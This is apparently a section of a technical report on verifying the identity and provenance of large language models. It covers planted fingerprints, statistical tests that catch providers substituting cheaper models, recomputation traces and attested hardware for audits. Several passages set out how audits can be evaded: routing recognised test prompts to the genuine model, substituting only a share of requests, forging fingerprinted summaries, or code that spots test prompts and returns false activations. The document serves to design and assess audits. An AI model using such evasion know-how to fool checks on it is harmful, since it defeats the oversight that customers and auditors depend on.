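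The third party has more to protect under this scheme. A leak of its files would expose every future test, so it might store the questions in separately encrypted batches and open one batch per dispute.

### A secret outside the model

Xiong and colleagues' iSeal protects the fingerprint with a secret encoder outside the model. The registration authority draws a key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to set up the encoder, a small network that turns a passage of text into code. The owner trains its model to recover the original passages from the code. Without the encoder, nobody can produce inputs that make the model do this. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, encoders with a wrong key never produced such inputs, even when the key was almost correct.

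In a dispute, the judge encodes a passage chosen by the authority, sends the result to the suspect service and compares the reply with the passage. The judge scores the comparison with BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many short word sequences two texts share, so the match doesn't have to be exact. The model also learns to reply in an error-correcting code, so that the judge can repair small changes. For the next dispute, the judge picks a new passage.

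Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned four of these on Alpaca, and all the fingerprints survived. Training a copy to forget one disclosed pair didn't remove the fingerprint, although it defeated the older methods they tried. Planting the fingerprint lowered Mistral 7B's average score on a set of language tests from 64% to 55%, although they call the loss minimal. The other three models in that comparison lost between one and three points.

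The long key makes it practically impossible for two owners to receive the same one. Xiong and colleagues estimated a separate risk, that an innocent model passes, by running 100 passages through each model before planting the fingerprint.

The provider could also detect the tests, because the encoded passages are strings of hexadecimal digits, which would probably stand out among customers' questions as clearly as the random strings in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment. The service could then refuse to answer, and error correction can't help with that. The provider also sees both the encoded passage and the recovered one in every test. Xiong and colleagues prove that a limited number of such pairs doesn't reveal the encoder, but the encoder in their main experiments is linear, and an observer can normally reconstruct a linear function from enough examples. The judge should therefore limit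 the number of tests, even though each uses a new passage.

Since an authority and a judge control the whole test, iSeal depends more heavily on third parties than Chain & Hash or scalable fingerprinting.

### Signals spread over ordinary answers

Later designs avoid fixed answers altogether. Gloaguen and colleagues train a model to favour certain words slightly whenever it replies to a prompt in French. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a new division after each word of text, and the model learns to choose green ones a little too often. In its simplest form, the test statistic is

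Z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/N),

where g is the share of green words in the replies, γ the share expected by chance and N the number of words. If γ is 25% and the tester collects 200,000 words, a share of 25.4% is already about four standard deviations too high. Words in a text aren't independent, so Gloaguen and colleagues add a correction to the denominator.

Each test used 1,000 questions and cost about $0.20. It found the signal in three models under all 30 conditions tried, including fine-tuning on French conversations. Any French question works, so the third party doesn't run out of questions. The secrets are the key and the choice of language. A provider that learned the language could refuse all French prompts, but it would also lose its French-speaking customers.

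*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by how it phrases its conclusions. The method, PROSE, teaches the model to end its solutions to mathematical problems with sentences that have one of a few structures. One example is a reference to the calculation, then "the result comes to", then the number. The wording can vary. The tester gives the suspect model 100 ordinary problems, and software counts the conclusions that have one of the structures.

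To set the threshold, Sun and colleagues first ran the test on three models without the fingerprint. None of them produced a match in 100 answers. A true rate of up to 2.95% would be compatible with that result at 95% confidence, so they used this figure:

100 × 0.0295 + √((100/2) · ln 1000) = 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.5,

which rounds up to 22 matches for a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000. This is a generous margin. If the answers were fully independent, ten matches would be enough.

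Fingerprinted models passed in all 57 combinations of model and condition. PROSE also works for medical questions, but it needs a higher threshold for them. Models without the fingerprint matched the medical structures in 6% to 10% of their answers, and the same calculation with the highest of these rates gives a threshold of 35. The fingerprinted models scored well above 90 under normal conditions, so the verdicts on them wouldn't change, but a heavily altered copy or, by chance, a model without the fingerprint might score between 22 and 35.

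PROSE is also the only method in Sun and colleagues' comparison that detected distillation. They trained a new model on 1,000 answers from the fingerprinted one. When only 50 of these were solutions to mathematical problems, the new model still produced 57 matches out of 100. A developer may welcome this, but it means that a match doesn't prove that anyone copied weights, because a company that had trained on answers it found on the internet might also fail the test.

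### Losses in independent tests

A provider can weaken a fingerprint deliberately, by filtering the model's answers or retraining it, or accidentally, through the standing instructions that most services give their models. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to acknowledge the user's question first was enough to push scalable fingerprinting below its threshold in two of three models.

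Sun and colleagues planted several fingerprints in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, and then fine-tuned it on four datasets. The fingerprints often performed much worse than their designers had reported.

| Fingerprint | Designers' result after fine-tuning | Sun and colleagues' retest |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Survived every time | 0 to 2 of 8 answers; detected in 3 of 4 cases |
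| Chain & Hash | Two matches within 1 to 270 rounds | 1 to 6 of 10 answers; detected in 2 of 4 |
| Scalable fingerprinting | 77% of 1,024 pairs survived | 0 of 1,024 answers; never detected |
| Gloaguen and colleagues' word signal | Detected every time | Detected in 1 of 4 |

PROSE passed all four of these tests, but Sun and colleagues were judging their own method, and the retest was somewhat unfair to the other methods. The public release of Chain & Hash lacked its answer list, so the team had to reconstruct it. They planted the word signal in mathematical answers, which allow less choice of words than French conversation does. Only 67% of the scalable fingerprints worked in this model even before fine-tuning.

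But Gloaguen and colleagues also found that scalable fingerprinting failed in 17 of 18 fine-tuned models. The method's high threshold explains some failures of this kind. With 1,024 questions and a limit of one false alarm in 1,000, the formula requires 401 matches. In Sun and colleagues' data, a heavily quantized Llama model gave 131 planted answers and so passed as innocent, although the same model without the fingerprint gave none. A threshold based on measurements of innocent models would have caught it, but no threshold could have caught the fine-tuned Qwen model, which gave no planted answers.

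Rewording the answers damages planted pairs more than rewording the questions does. Russinovich and colleagues report that Chain & Hash kept 79% of its strength when another model reworded the questions, but only two of its ten answers survived when that model reworded the replies, the minimum for a claim under their rule. They point out that rewording every reply is expensive and can make the service worse.

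Merging the owner's model with others also weakens fingerprints, because it dilutes the owner's weights. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MERGEPRINT*, found that two older kinds of fingerprint nearly vanished when the owner's model made up half of the mixture or less. Their own fingerprint, which they trained on simulated mixtures, remained detectable when the owner's share was 10%. They merged only models that came from the same base, which is the usual practice.

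### Tests with nothing planted

A developer that released its model without preparing it can still look for natural fingerprints in the answers. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions. For each question, the owner picks an answer its model is unlikely to give, then searches for extra text that makes the model choose it. Derivatives tend to switch to the same letter, while unrelated models do so less often. The tester only has to count letters, so the wording of the service's replies doesn't matter.

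The paper measures success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. The average over four model families was 0.986, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 for three earlier methods. The AUC was 1 for three of the families, which implies about 0.94 for the fourth. With only four possible answers, however, an unrelated model will often match by chance. If it matched a quarter of the time, the third party would need at least 12 matches out of 20 to keep false alarms below one in 1,000. The questions also have to stay secret, as they do for planted pairs.

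*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes TOPF, a method that doesn't use secret questions. TOPF sends ordinary problems to the suspect service and feeds the replies to the owner's model and several unrelated public models, each of which computes the probability of every word. If a reply comes from a model derived from the owner's, its pattern of probabilities should resemble the owner's model more closely than the public ones. A small neural network, trained beforehand on replies from the owner's model and the public models, makes this comparison.

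With a false-alarm rate of 3%, TOPF detected between 87% and 100% of the derivatives of five models, but only 54% of those of Llama 3.1. Detection improved with more questions, rising for one model from 69% with three questions to 89% with 20. Fine-tuned and merged models were harder to recognise than quantized ones.

A false-alarm rate of 3% is thirty times as high as one in 1,000. If a developer tested 100 services and one of them ran a copy, it could expect about three false alarms and at most one correct alarm. Yang and colleagues recommend treating the result as supporting evidence, not definitive proof. TOPF is therefore better suited to choosing which services to investigate further.

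It also changes what the third party has to hold, because the questions can be public but computing the probabilities requires the developer's weights, which the developer doesn't want to hand over. The third party could collect the rival's replies, mix them with replies from unrelated models and send them all to the developer without labels. The developer would return a score for each reply, and only the third party would know which scores belonged to the rival. This would make it harder for the developer to bias the result, though one that had studied the rival's style might still recognise some of its replies.

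## Checking which model a service is running

A provider can save money by serving a smaller model, an older version or a heavily compressed copy under the name of the model the customer is paying for. A test for this kind of substitution has to be stricter than a test for copying, because a fine-tuned derivative should count as a match in a dispute over copying, but a customer who ordered the original would want the test to reject it.

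The auditor therefore needs a reference copy of the named model that both sides accept as genuine. The third party's main role is to supply this copy, and how hard that is depends on whether the weights are public.

### Where the reference comes from

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model's weights and produce reference answers, but few customers can do this for the largest models. As Gao, Liang and Guestrin note in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), most people who use the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 have to rely on outside services because of its size. A third party could run such a model once and share the answers with everyone.

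For a closed model, only the developer can supply the reference. If the customer suspects a reseller, the auditor can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for most of the 16 models they studied in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They collected 5,000 reference answers per model and reused them in every later audit. Collecting the answers cost between $0.06 and $0.96 per model for the four models they priced.

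When the customer suspects the developer itself, the reference and the answers under test come from the same company. The developer could run the genuine model for the auditor's account and a cheaper one for everybody else. Without the developer's help, an auditor can only compare the service's answers from two different dates. That reveals a change of model, but not whether the first model was the right one. To learn more, the auditor needs the weights, or reference answers that the developer produced under the auditor's supervision. Even then, the developer decides which weights the name refers to, so the auditor can at most check that the service is running the weights the developer committed to earlier.

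### Comparing two sets of answers

Two copies of the same model often answer the same question differently, so the auditor must collect many answers from each source and compare the two collections. Gao and colleagues compare them with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which requires only a way to score how similar two answers are. Their score counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank closed in 1972" match at four of five positions.

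Let P be the answers from the reference and Q the answers from the service. The estimate is

MMD = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2 s(P, Q),

where s(P, Q) is the average similarity between an answer from P and one from Q, and s(P, P) is the average similarity between two different answers from P. If both sources run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero. If they run different models, answers tend to resemble others from their own source more closely, and the MMD is positive.

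Suppose the auditor asks each source four times to name a colour. The reference answers "red" three times and "blue" once, while the service answers "blue" three times and "red" once. Within each source, three of the six pairs of answers agree, a rate of 0.5. Between the two sources, six of the 16 pairs agree, a rate of 0.375. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain that value. The auditor pools all eight answers, splits them at random into two groups of four and computes the MMD again. Of the 70 possible splits, 34 give an MMD of at least 0.25, so the p-value is 34/70, or 0.49, and these answers do not show a difference between the sources. With 40 answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than one split in 10,000 would reach the observed value. Auditors commonly report a difference when the p-value is 5% or less, so they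 accept a false alarm for one honest service in 20.

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts, in five languages, by up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per extract, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of five open models with a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. It detected complete replacement by another model every time, except within the Llama family, where power for some pairs was about 75%.

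Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had much less success with the same test. When the provider served compressed versions of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it wrongly flags honest services. They also measured large distances between instances of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and concluded that differences in the software that runs a model can cause false results.

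### Honest services that fail

The MMD responds to any difference in the answers, including differences that have nothing to do with the weights. For example, a provider may add a system prompt, standing instructions placed before the customer's question. It may also change the temperature, which controls how varied the word choice is, or penalise repeated words.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of system prompts on five small open models. They kept the weights the same and added a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions as a system prompt. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases. The single space caused this error for three of the five models. Another test, RUT, which checks how each answer ranks among reference answers, was wrong in eight cases.

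AgentProv, their alternative, ignores the text and records which tools a model picks, such as email or calendar software. The auditor offers several tools that do the same job, for example Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending a message, and counts how often the model chooses each. Models have stable preferences, and a system prompt rarely changes them. A full audit makes 50 attempts at each of 20 situations, and the 1,000 requests cost well under a dollar.

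Wang and colleagues report that AgentProv raised one false alarm in the 15 cases (7%), but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 32%. The test also told apart all 630 pairs they formed from 36 open models. The two older tests did too, so AgentProv's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. When Wang and colleagues trained a substitute to imitate the claimed model's tool choices, it passed in the situations it was trained on but failed in new ones. The situations therefore have to stay secret, like planted questions, because a provider that learns them can defeat the test.

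Miao and colleagues use simpler questions. They ask a service to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours, and each model picks some options more often than others. Asking five questions 50 times each costs between $0.003 and $0.048 in total. A chi-squared test compares the counts for each question with the reference, and a formula combines the five p-values so that one very small value can decide the outcome. Across 240 combinations of claimed and actual model, the evidence clearly separated substitutes from honest services. For the four claimed models they examined more closely, over 99.5% of verdicts were correct.

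Those honest services used the same settings as the reference. Miao and colleagues also tested 26 changes to the settings while serving the claimed model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after each minor change, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits after each moderate change, such as an instruction to answer in a particular data format. An auditor who doesn't know the provider's settings can't treat such a failure as evidence of fraud.

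### A list of permitted settings

More data makes these false alarms more frequent, because a large enough sample will reveal even a harmless difference. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CertClaim* for services that run open models as coding agents. When they compared honest services with a single reference configuration, the average false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four.

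In their remedy, a claim consists of a model and a list of configurations in which the provider may run it. The auditor runs the genuine model in every configuration g on the list and computes a p-value p_g for the service against each. It rejects the claim only if

max_g p_g ≤ 0.05,

which means that the evidence rules out every permitted configuration. If the p-values for three configurations are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.40, the service passes because the third one could explain its behaviour.

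CertClaim combines several kinds of evidence, such as the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests code, the length of its messages, and the probability of its words under the claimed model. All of this evidence must fit a single configuration. For example, a service fails if its order of work fits only configuration A and its choice of words fits only configuration B. This rule detected a 4-bit version of one model every time that version ran in a permitted configuration. When Lu and colleagues instead matched each kind of evidence to its own best-fitting configuration, they detected it only 66.7% of the time.

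Lu and colleagues tested eight claimed models in 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set. CertClaim kept false alarms acceptably low in all 18, Gao and colleagues' test in one, and AgentProv in none. The standard for "acceptably low" was lenient. A rate of 7.1% in one setting passed because the sample was too small to show that the true rate was above 5%. AgentProv's result conflicts with the 7% false alarm rate that Wang and colleagues reported. Lu and colleagues included bigger changes, such as switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning, but AgentProv accused 20% of honest services even in the default configuration. They had rebuilt AgentProv from its published description, which may explain part of the gap.

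CertClaim is weakest against merged models. When Lu and colleagues mixed the claimed model with up to 25% of its predecessor, the result behaved so much like the claimed model that no method they tried could reliably tell the two apart.

Someone also has to write the list of permitted configurations. Lu and colleagues compiled theirs from public documentation, and counted an official 8-bit version of a model as permitted but an official 4-bit version as a substitute. Customers might classify these versions differently. A third party could ask each provider to declare its configurations in advance, so that customers know what the model's name covers. It would have to keep these lists short, since each extra configuration makes it easier for a substitute to pass as a permitted version.

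### Replacing only some requests

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only a share π of requests. If P is the distribution of the genuine model's answers and R that of the substitute, the service's answers follow

Q = (1 − π)P + πR.

The difference between Q and P is π(R − P). The MMD is a squared distance, so it scales with π². Replacing 10% of requests therefore produces only 1% of the MMD that replacing all of them would, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

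In Wang and colleagues' results, a provider could send half of its requests to a cheaper model without being detected. When a service claimed to run GPT-4o but sent some requests to GPT-4o mini, AgentProv detected the substitution at 60% of requests but missed it at 50%. For GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, it also missed the substitution at 60%.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, avoid part of the problem by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. For every token in an answer, they compute the surprisal s_t, which is minus the logarithm of the token's probability under the claimed model at temperature T. They subtract the surprisal they would expect on average, H_t, and divide the total by its expected spread:

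z(T) = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²),

where σ_t² is the variance of the surprisal. Suppose an answer contains 100 places where the model would pick one word with a probability of 90% and another with a probability of 10%. The model should pick the unlikely word about ten times. If the answer contains it 20 times, z is 3.3.

The audit then takes three steps.

1. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch average closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
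2. It counts the answers whose score is still above 3.
3. It compares the count with a threshold from the genuine model, which it has run locally in 16 to 19 permitted configurations. The configuration with the highest threshold decides.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Mei and colleagues tried it on 26 commercial services that they classed as honest from the providers' documentation and a short test, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the median probability of detecting it was 0.99 across 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. RUT and the test by Gao and colleagues, calibrated on the same configurations, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison.

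The method failed badly in one case, when services substituted Qwen3.6-27B for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the audit caught none of the services that used the older model for 10% of requests, and only 7% of those that used it for 25%. Services with 4-bit weights also passed almost every time on short answers.

The audit results also depended on which configurations were permitted. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that penalise repeated words, the Qwen developer's own service failed 26.9% of audits with short answers. A service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

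Miao and colleagues also estimate the share of replaced requests. If the genuine model answers "7" 60% of the time, a substitute does so 20% of the time and the service does so 50% of the time, then the substitute is handling a quarter of the requests. In simulations that resampled stored answers, the typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests, half of them replaced. The estimate assumes that every question is equally likely to reach the substitute. A provider that recognised the five questions could send them all to the genuine model.

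Audits are harder to recognise when their test questions look like ordinary traffic. Lu and colleagues gave a simple text classifier ten leaked audits, and it then recognised at least 99.6% of the audits built from synthetic tasks. It recognised at most 1.1% of the audits built from reports of real software faults, which came from the same projects as other customers' requests.

### Audits of commercial services

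In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (particular models at particular providers) offering four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5% false-positive rate, the test would have flagged only one or two by chance if all 31 had matched, so most of the 11 differences are probably real. Some endpoints' answers were further from those of the published weights than an entirely different model's would have been. Given Wang and colleagues' experiment with a single space, these differences don't show how many providers had changed the weights.

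Wang and colleagues tested nine endpoints for open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models run by many providers. Gao and colleagues' test rejected eight of them, RUT rejected seven, and AgentProv rejected two. The providers don't disclose what they run, so outsiders can't tell which test was right.

The one independent clue was the number of tokens that providers reported for each prompt. If that number is higher than the auditor's own count for the same text, the provider has probably added something. Five of the nine endpoints reported extra tokens, and AgentProv accepted four of those five. All three tests rejected the fifth, which had about 25 extra tokens. All three also rejected an endpoint for the model Mistral Nemo, which is the stronger suspect because it showed no extra tokens. In a wider scan of 75 endpoints, 44% reported counts that didn't fit the model's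 official prompt format.

Resellers of closed models have a mixed record. Nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter all matched OpenAI's own service. But Wang and colleagues cite a survey of less official resellers in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check, including one sold as GPT-5 that ran GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

### Preparing a closed model for audits

An auditor that can't obtain a reference during an audit could prepare one beforehand with the developer's help. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose planting a fingerprint in the short reasoning summaries that some services show next to their answers. The fingerprint resembles Gloaguen and colleagues' favoured words, but the auditor picks a separate set for each model, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains an adapter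 that makes the model prefer those words in its summaries. During an audit, the auditor needs only its secret key, a summary and the model's claimed name.

In tests on four open models with up to 7 billion weights, the auditor detected 97.5% to 100% of substituted summaries on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The adapter did not reduce the quality of the developer's answers because it affects only the summaries.

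If the service produces answers and summaries separately, a provider can evade the check by using the genuine model for the short summary and a cheaper one for the long answer. The provider also has to run the adapter without being able to copy it, which requires a service run by the auditor or some other protected arrangement. A forger who trained another model on genuine summaries got up to 62.9% of the forged summaries accepted, depending on the pair of models.

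### Recomputing individual answers

A third party that holds the model's weights can check individual answers instead of comparing collections of answers. The provider saves a trace of the model's internal activity with every answer. The third party picks some requests at random, runs each prompt and answer through its own copy of the model, and compares the result with the saved trace.

An ordinary hash of the model's activations wouldn't work, because graphics processors on different machines may add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found in *TOPLOC* that rounding disturbs large values least, so they built their method on the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer.

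1. After every 32 new tokens, the provider finds the positions and values of the 128 largest activations.
2. It computes a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and stores its coefficients. The arithmetic uses whole numbers with remainders, to avoid further rounding.
3. The third party runs the whole text through its copy of the model and finds its own 128 largest activations.
4. It evaluates the provider's polynomial at those positions and checks that the stored values are close to its own.

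Suppose we use two points instead of 128, and the largest activations are 5 at position 1 and 7 at position 2. The polynomial through both points is y = 2x + 3, so the provider stores only the numbers 2 and 3. A third party that finds its largest activations at the same positions evaluates the polynomial there and gets 5 and 7. With a different model, it would usually evaluate the polynomial at other positions and get values that don't match its activations.

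The trace takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The trace for a 4,096-token answer takes about 33 kilobytes. Checking is much faster than generating, because the model can process a finished text in one pass but needs a separate pass for every new token.

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models with 8 to 10 billion weights. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the two sides used different graphics processors. The check accepts a trace in which up to 38 of the 128 values differ in their order of magnitude, as long as the others are close. In practice, the order of magnitude matched for about 99.5% of the values.

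The comparison does not show which model chose the words. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the claimed model over the finished text once, and save a valid trace. It would need only one fast pass of the claimed model instead of thousands of slow ones.

A shared random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices, can close this gap. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) contrasts checks that use a shared seed with tests such as Gao and colleagues', which only compare distributions. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the seed produces the random number 0.73, the genuine model answers "no". The third party can repeat this calculation for every word. Rounding will occasionally change a choice, but a text from another model should contain many words that don't match the calculation. The two sides have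 to fix the seed beforehand, or the provider could search for one that fits the text.

SVIP, an older method, avoids a full recomputation. As Ong and colleagues describe it, a small extra model turns the last layer's activations into a fingerprint that depends on the prompt and on a secret that changes regularly. A trusted third party must periodically retrain the small model, and the provider must not learn the customers' secret. Ong and colleagues, whose own method competes with SVIP, object that a provider could get the secret by signing up as a customer.

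### What the third party would see

Recomputation requires more trust in the third party than comparing answers does. For a closed model, the third party needs a full copy of the weights, which creates a second place they could be stolen from. It also reads the prompts and answers it checks. If the provider adds a secret system prompt, the third party needs that too, because without it even a genuine trace won't match. Attested hardware could run the check without showing this material to the third party's staff. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the recomputation, but it would take far more computation.

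| | Comparing answers | Recomputing them |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's cooperation | Not needed for open models or resellers | A trace or an agreed seed for every answer |
| What the third party holds | Reference answers and secret questions, and for some tests the weights | The weights, any system prompt, and the prompts and answers it checks |
| Changes of temperature | Can cause false alarms | Don't affect a TOPLOC trace, but the seed check has to know the setting |
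| Result | Evidence about a batch of answers | A verdict on each answer |
| Cost | Usually less than a dollar in fees | One pass of the model per answer, plus storage for the traces |
| Customers' prompts | Not needed | Visible to the third party, unless it sends its own |

Recomputation is much better at detecting partial substitution because it tests each answer separately. If a provider replaces 10% of its answers and the third party checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one replacement is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Checking 44 answers gives a 99% chance. If the provider replaces only 1%, the same chance requires checking 459. These figures assume that the check never misses a substituted answer and that the provider can't predict which answers the third party will check.

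The third party can protect customers' privacy by opening an ordinary account and checking only the answers to its own prompts. The provider might then recognise the account and treat it better than other accounts. Customers can reduce that risk by occasionally forwarding an answer, with its trace, to the third party, which reveals only the conversations they choose to share.

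## Running the check inside attested hardware

A third party that compares two models from their weights, or recomputes a service's answers, has to hold files that its employees could copy. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter, as long as the hardware's protections work. If the check runs inside a TEE, the developer and the rival have to trust the hardware and a published program, but not the third party's staff. Xu and Sheng don't specify the "secure environment" in their escrow proposal, but a TEE is the obvious candidate.

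The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that stay on the chip, so an operator who reads the memory finds only ciphertext. Older TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This makes it easier to run a large language model inside the TEE, but users then have to trust that operating system too, as Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

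### Attestation step by step

Suppose a developer wants to send its weights to a program on somebody else's machine. The machine's operator could run an ordinary server and claim that it was a trusted execution environment (TEE). To rule this out, the hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code and data in the TEE.

1. The hardware hashes the program as it loads it. This hash is the program's measurement.
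2. The program generates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can decrypt it.
3. The hardware signs the measurement together with the public key. The manufacturer has issued a certificate for the signing key.
4. The developer checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with the value it expects.
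5. If they match, the developer encrypts its weights with the public key and sends them.

The signature covers the public key, so the operator can't forward a genuine attestation with its own key swapped in. The developer can also send a random number for the hardware to sign, which stops the operator from replaying an old attestation.

The expected value in step 4 must not come from the operator. If the program's source code is public and always compiles to the same file, the developer can compile it and calculate the measurement. Otherwise, somebody has to publish the compiled program.

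The measurement covers only what the TEE loads at the start. A weights file arrives later, so the program has to hash it and have the hardware sign that hash too. The developer has already checked the program, so it can rely on the hash of the weights that the program computes.

### Comparing two secret models

Nobody appears to have built a TEE that compares two companies' models for signs of copying, but the necessary parts exist. In the running case, the check could work as follows.

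1. The developer and the rival agree on a published program and commit to their weights. A third party then chooses the prompts and the cut-off.
2. A host that neither company controls starts the program in a TEE. The companies and the third party check its attestation and send their files in encrypted form.
3. The program decrypts the files, confirms that the weights match the commitments, computes both fingerprints and compares them.
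4. The program releases only the verdict v, and the hardware signs

H(h_D ‖ h_R ‖ h_Q ‖ τ ‖ v),

where h_D and h_R are the hashes of the developer's and the rival's weights, h_Q is the hash of the prompts and τ is the cut-off. The program then shuts down.

Neither company learns the score or sees the other's weights. The program computes the rival's fingerprint from its weights, so the rival can't enter an invented one, as it could in the cryptographic comparison of two vectors. Because the program has both models, it can also use a fingerprint that survives shuffling, such as REEF. Every run uses a new key, so nobody can repeat the comparison thousands of times unless the developer keeps sending its weights.

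A rival that copied the model has both sets of weights, so it can run the check on its own machines and keep altering the copy until it passes. Keeping the prompts secret until both sides have committed makes these trial runs less reliable.

The nearest working system runs on consumer devices. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, set out to let manufacturers block unauthorised models on their hardware. The manufacturer plants a fingerprint in the activations of each layer, and a TEE on the device regularly checks a few layers at random. If an attacker has replaced t of the model's L layers and the TEE checks k per round, the chance of escaping r rounds is

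(C(L − t, k) / C(L, k))ʳ.

An attacker who replaces 8 of 32 layers has a 30% chance of escaping one four-layer check, but only a 0.2% chance of escaping five. The device also monitors the memory that holds the model, so nobody can swap the model between checks. But the system looks for one known fingerprint and trusts the device's operating system, whereas a dispute involves two secret models and a host that may be dishonest.

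### Attestable Audits

A verdict from the TEE applies to the file the rival submitted, which may not be the model its customers use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this binding problem for safety testing. An auditor has secret test questions, a provider has secret weights, and customers want to know that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. The design has three stages, each in a fresh TEE. The first two post their results to a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed.

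In the optional preparation stage, the provider sends its encrypted model to the TEE, which quantizes it, hashes both versions and returns the quantized version in encrypted form. The attestation contains both hashes, so outsiders can tell that the second model is a quantized version of the first, even though the hashes look unrelated and both models are secret. Schnabl and colleagues note that a preparation stage could also cover fine-tuning.

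In the audit stage, the provider sends its weights and the auditor sends its test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox to keep the auditor's code and the model from interfering with the rest of the program. It releases only an overall score R, with an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. In the paper's pseudocode, the signature covers only the hashes, and the program publishes the score separately. An operator could change the score as it leaves the TEE, so a real system has to sign the score too, as the paper's text describes.

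The inference stage ties the result to the answers that customers receive.

1. A new TEE downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own.
2. The provider loads its encrypted weights. The program hashes them and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the earlier attestations.
3. The customer checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt p.
4. The program returns the answer x with a fresh attestation covering H(M), p, x and R, where M is the model.

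Suppose the audit compares the developer's model with the rival's. If the rival submits a clean model and then tries to serve the copy, the program in the inference stage won't run the copy. The rival can pass the audit only by serving its customers the clean model.

The check works for customers who connect to the attested service and verify the attestations. The rival could still run a second service without a TEE for everyone else, so a court or marketplace would have to require attestation for all of the rival's services. Each update to the weights also changes the hash, so it requires either a new audit or an attested preparation stage that links the new file to the old one.

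The program must also run the rival's weights with published code. If the rival supplied its own code for a secret model design, that code could recognise the test prompts and return false activations. A sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the false values would be ordinary output.

### Speed and cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, a TEE service from Amazon Web Services. Because memory was limited, they used a 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three test sets and compared the prototype with ordinary machines.

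| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four processor cores, with the TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Eight processor cores, no TEE | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), no TEE, unquantized model | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the prototype in a TEE costs about 48 times as much as inference on a GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure compares ordinary processor cores with the GPU, $2.61 to $0.12. Most of the difference comes from doing without a GPU. The TEE slowed generation by only 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine.

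Quantization and a shorter context also made the answers worse. The model in the TEE answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the unquantized model on the GPU. A fingerprint would degrade less, since quantization barely changed it in Xu and Sheng's tests.

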